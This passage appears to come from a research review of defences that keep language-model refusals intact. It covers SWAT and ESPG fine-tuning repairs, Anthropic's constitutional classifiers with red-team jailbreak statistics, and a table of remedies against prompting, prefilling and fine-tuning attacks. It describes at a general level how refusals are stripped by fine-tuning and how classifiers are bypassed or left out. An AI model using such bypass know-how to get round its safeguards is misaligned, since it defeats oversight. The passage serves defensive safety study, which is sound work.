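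O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly undid the effects of most methods that suppress biology knowledge after pretraining. This is a reason for caution about tamper-resistant refusal, though such refusal might hold up better or worse than those methods.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure Tuning* that the original developer has to apply Booster and similar methods during safety training, which a customer who receives the finished model usually can't do. They propose SWAT, a method that the customer can use instead.

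SWAT builds on the finding that some parts of a network affect its representation of harm less than others. Du and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions that differ only in a few harmful words and trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Cao, Lyu and colleagues measured a similar loss just before the answer.

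They then set half of the weights in selected attention modules to zero and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Modules whose zeroing barely lowered accuracy, mostly in the deeper layers, form the robust set. Fine-tuning starts with this set alone and later extends to all the modules that ordinary fine-tuning would train. By then the robust modules have already learned part of the task, so the others change less. Training only the robust set kept attack success fairly low but didn't improve performance on the task, so SWAT needs the second phase.

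The next table shows attack success after fine-tuning on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions.

| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| SWAT | 27.8 | 31.4 | 55.9 |
| SWAT plus 1,000 safety examples | 24.8 | 11.0 | 20.9 |

Task accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of modules matters, at least for the Llama models. Starting with a random set of the same size left Llama 2's attack success rate at 60.6%.

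SWAT alone helped Qwen2 much less, and most of that model's improvement came when Du and colleagues added safety examples. For Llama 2, safety examples without SWAT gave 35.3%. The table has no such figure for the other two models, so it can't show how much SWAT adds to safety examples for them.

When the fine-tuning data included 100 harmful examples, SWAT lowered Llama 2's rate only from 67.1% to 53.4%. Adding safety examples without SWAT did better, at 46.4%. A customer with access to safety data should probably start by adding it, as the results on replay also suggest, and treat SWAT as an addition. SWAT takes 1.28 to 2.07 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the main comparison doesn't report over-refusal. SWAT doesn't protect against someone who wants to remove the refusals, since they can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

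### Repairing a reasoning model

Latif and colleagues' method, ESPG, acts after the damage has occurred. They tested it on VibeThinker-3B, a small open model built on Qwen2.5 3B with extensive reasoning training.

ESPG uses evolution strategies, which don't need gradients. Each iteration makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. If ĝ is the average of the random changes, weighted by score, the update is

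θ_new = θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the model before the repair. The last term pulls the weights back towards θ₀ to preserve reasoning ability.

For a harmful request, a Claude model grades the answer (gₐ) and the visible reasoning (gᵣ) from 1, for no harmful help, to 5, for complete help. The reward is

0.75 · (5 − gₐ)/4 + 0.25 · (5 − gᵣ)/4.

A refusal that follows fully harmful reasoning therefore scores 0.75 instead of 1. For a harmless request, the reward rises from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully helpful answer. A response with no final answer scores 0 in either case.

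During training, the model receives a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. Without it, every sampled answer to a difficult request might be unsafe. The answers would then all get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from that request, as in a GRPO group with equal scores. Latif and colleagues remove the system prompt for testing because users of an open model can't be relied on to supply one.

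The training set had only 30 requests, half of them harmful. The test used 200 other harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

| Model | Unsafe responses (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.5 | — |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| After ESPG | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| After ESPG without the pull towards θ₀ | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| After GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

ESPG brought the unsafe rate back to about that of the Qwen model, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. The unsafe rate fell by 5.5 points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6). This interval covers variation between prompts but not between training runs, and Latif and colleagues ran each method only once. Variation between post-training seeds of the size Chang and colleagues measured could explain part of the drop.

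The GRPO result doesn't show that evolution strategies are better, because that run used 1,000 different requests and generated 19,200 training responses, compared with 90,000 for ESPG. The same Claude model also supplied the reward and scored the test responses, and earlier exploratory runs had used the test requests. Over-refusal has not yet been measured on an independent set. A comparison with SFT on a few dozen safety-reasoning examples would be especially useful because that method worked well for Yong and Bach.

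### Classifiers outside the model

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and use separate classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. These work regardless of the order of the model's training stages. They can also catch a harmful answer that follows a forced opening, since they don't depend on the model's own refusal.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trained its first system on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

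The first system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm visible only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. To save computation, they then added a first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe on Claude's activations, which the model computes anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe can be useful even when the model fails to refuse.

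Human testers tried to jailbreak each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
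| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system adds about 1% to the compute used. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The reductions in compute and refusals are clearer than the gain in robustness, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no more robust than the first one in the table, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The target questions and rewards for testers also changed between versions. Experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

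The false refusal rate depends heavily on the subject and on how cautious the provider wants to be. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic describes as a "safety margin" that makes missing a harmful one less likely. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that new rules and retraining of the classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. It gives no figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so the effect on protection is unknown.

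Providers can update a classifier without retraining the main model. After a report of a method for bypassing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block that method.

External classifiers and probes do not protect models with downloadable weights, because whoever runs the model also controls the software around it and can leave them out. Open filters such as Llama Guard help only people who choose to run them. On a hosted model, external classifiers can stay in place after a customer's fine-tuning, but a probe may need retraining because fine-tuning can shift the activations it relies on.

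### Remedies against three threats

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, before and after each remedy, unless otherwise noted. The models, attacks and judges differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the remedies. "Target" marks a threat that a method is meant to address but for which the studies above report no figure. A dash means those studies report no result for that combination, though others may have tested it.

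The biggest gap is protection against further training. Most of the remedies with good results there require whoever does the tuning to cooperate. Filtering is the main exception, but it withholds knowledge from the model and doesn't teach it to refuse.

| Remedy | Prompting | Prefilling | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Fails if the prompt supplies the knowledge | — | Substantial resistance after about 10,000 steps |
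| Safety reflections in pretraining and SFT | 35.7 → 1.6 | 64.2 → 7.5 | 79.5 after harmful tuning without the provider's safeguards |
| Recovery examples | 36.5 → 18.4 | 57.0 → 4.5 | Still vulnerable to harmful examples |
| Decoupled refusal training | 70.6 → 8.8 | Safe in one check, no baseline | — |
| ReSA, SFT | 34.7 → 4.2 | Better than the original model | — |
| Adversarial training on activations | Target | — | — |
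| Tamper-resistant training | — | — | Target |
| First-token protection | — | — | 88.9 → 4.6, if the provider controls the tuning |
| SWAT | — | — | 61.2 → 27.8 with harmless data, 67.1 → 53.4 with some harmful data |
| 50 safety examples in reasoning training | 90.7 → 19.7 | 92.1 → 14.6 | 80.2 → 4.9 on plain requests |
| ESPG | 15.4 → 9.9 on plain requests | — | — |
| External classifiers, first generation | 86 → 4.4 | — | Can stay in place on hosted models, removable from downloaded ones |
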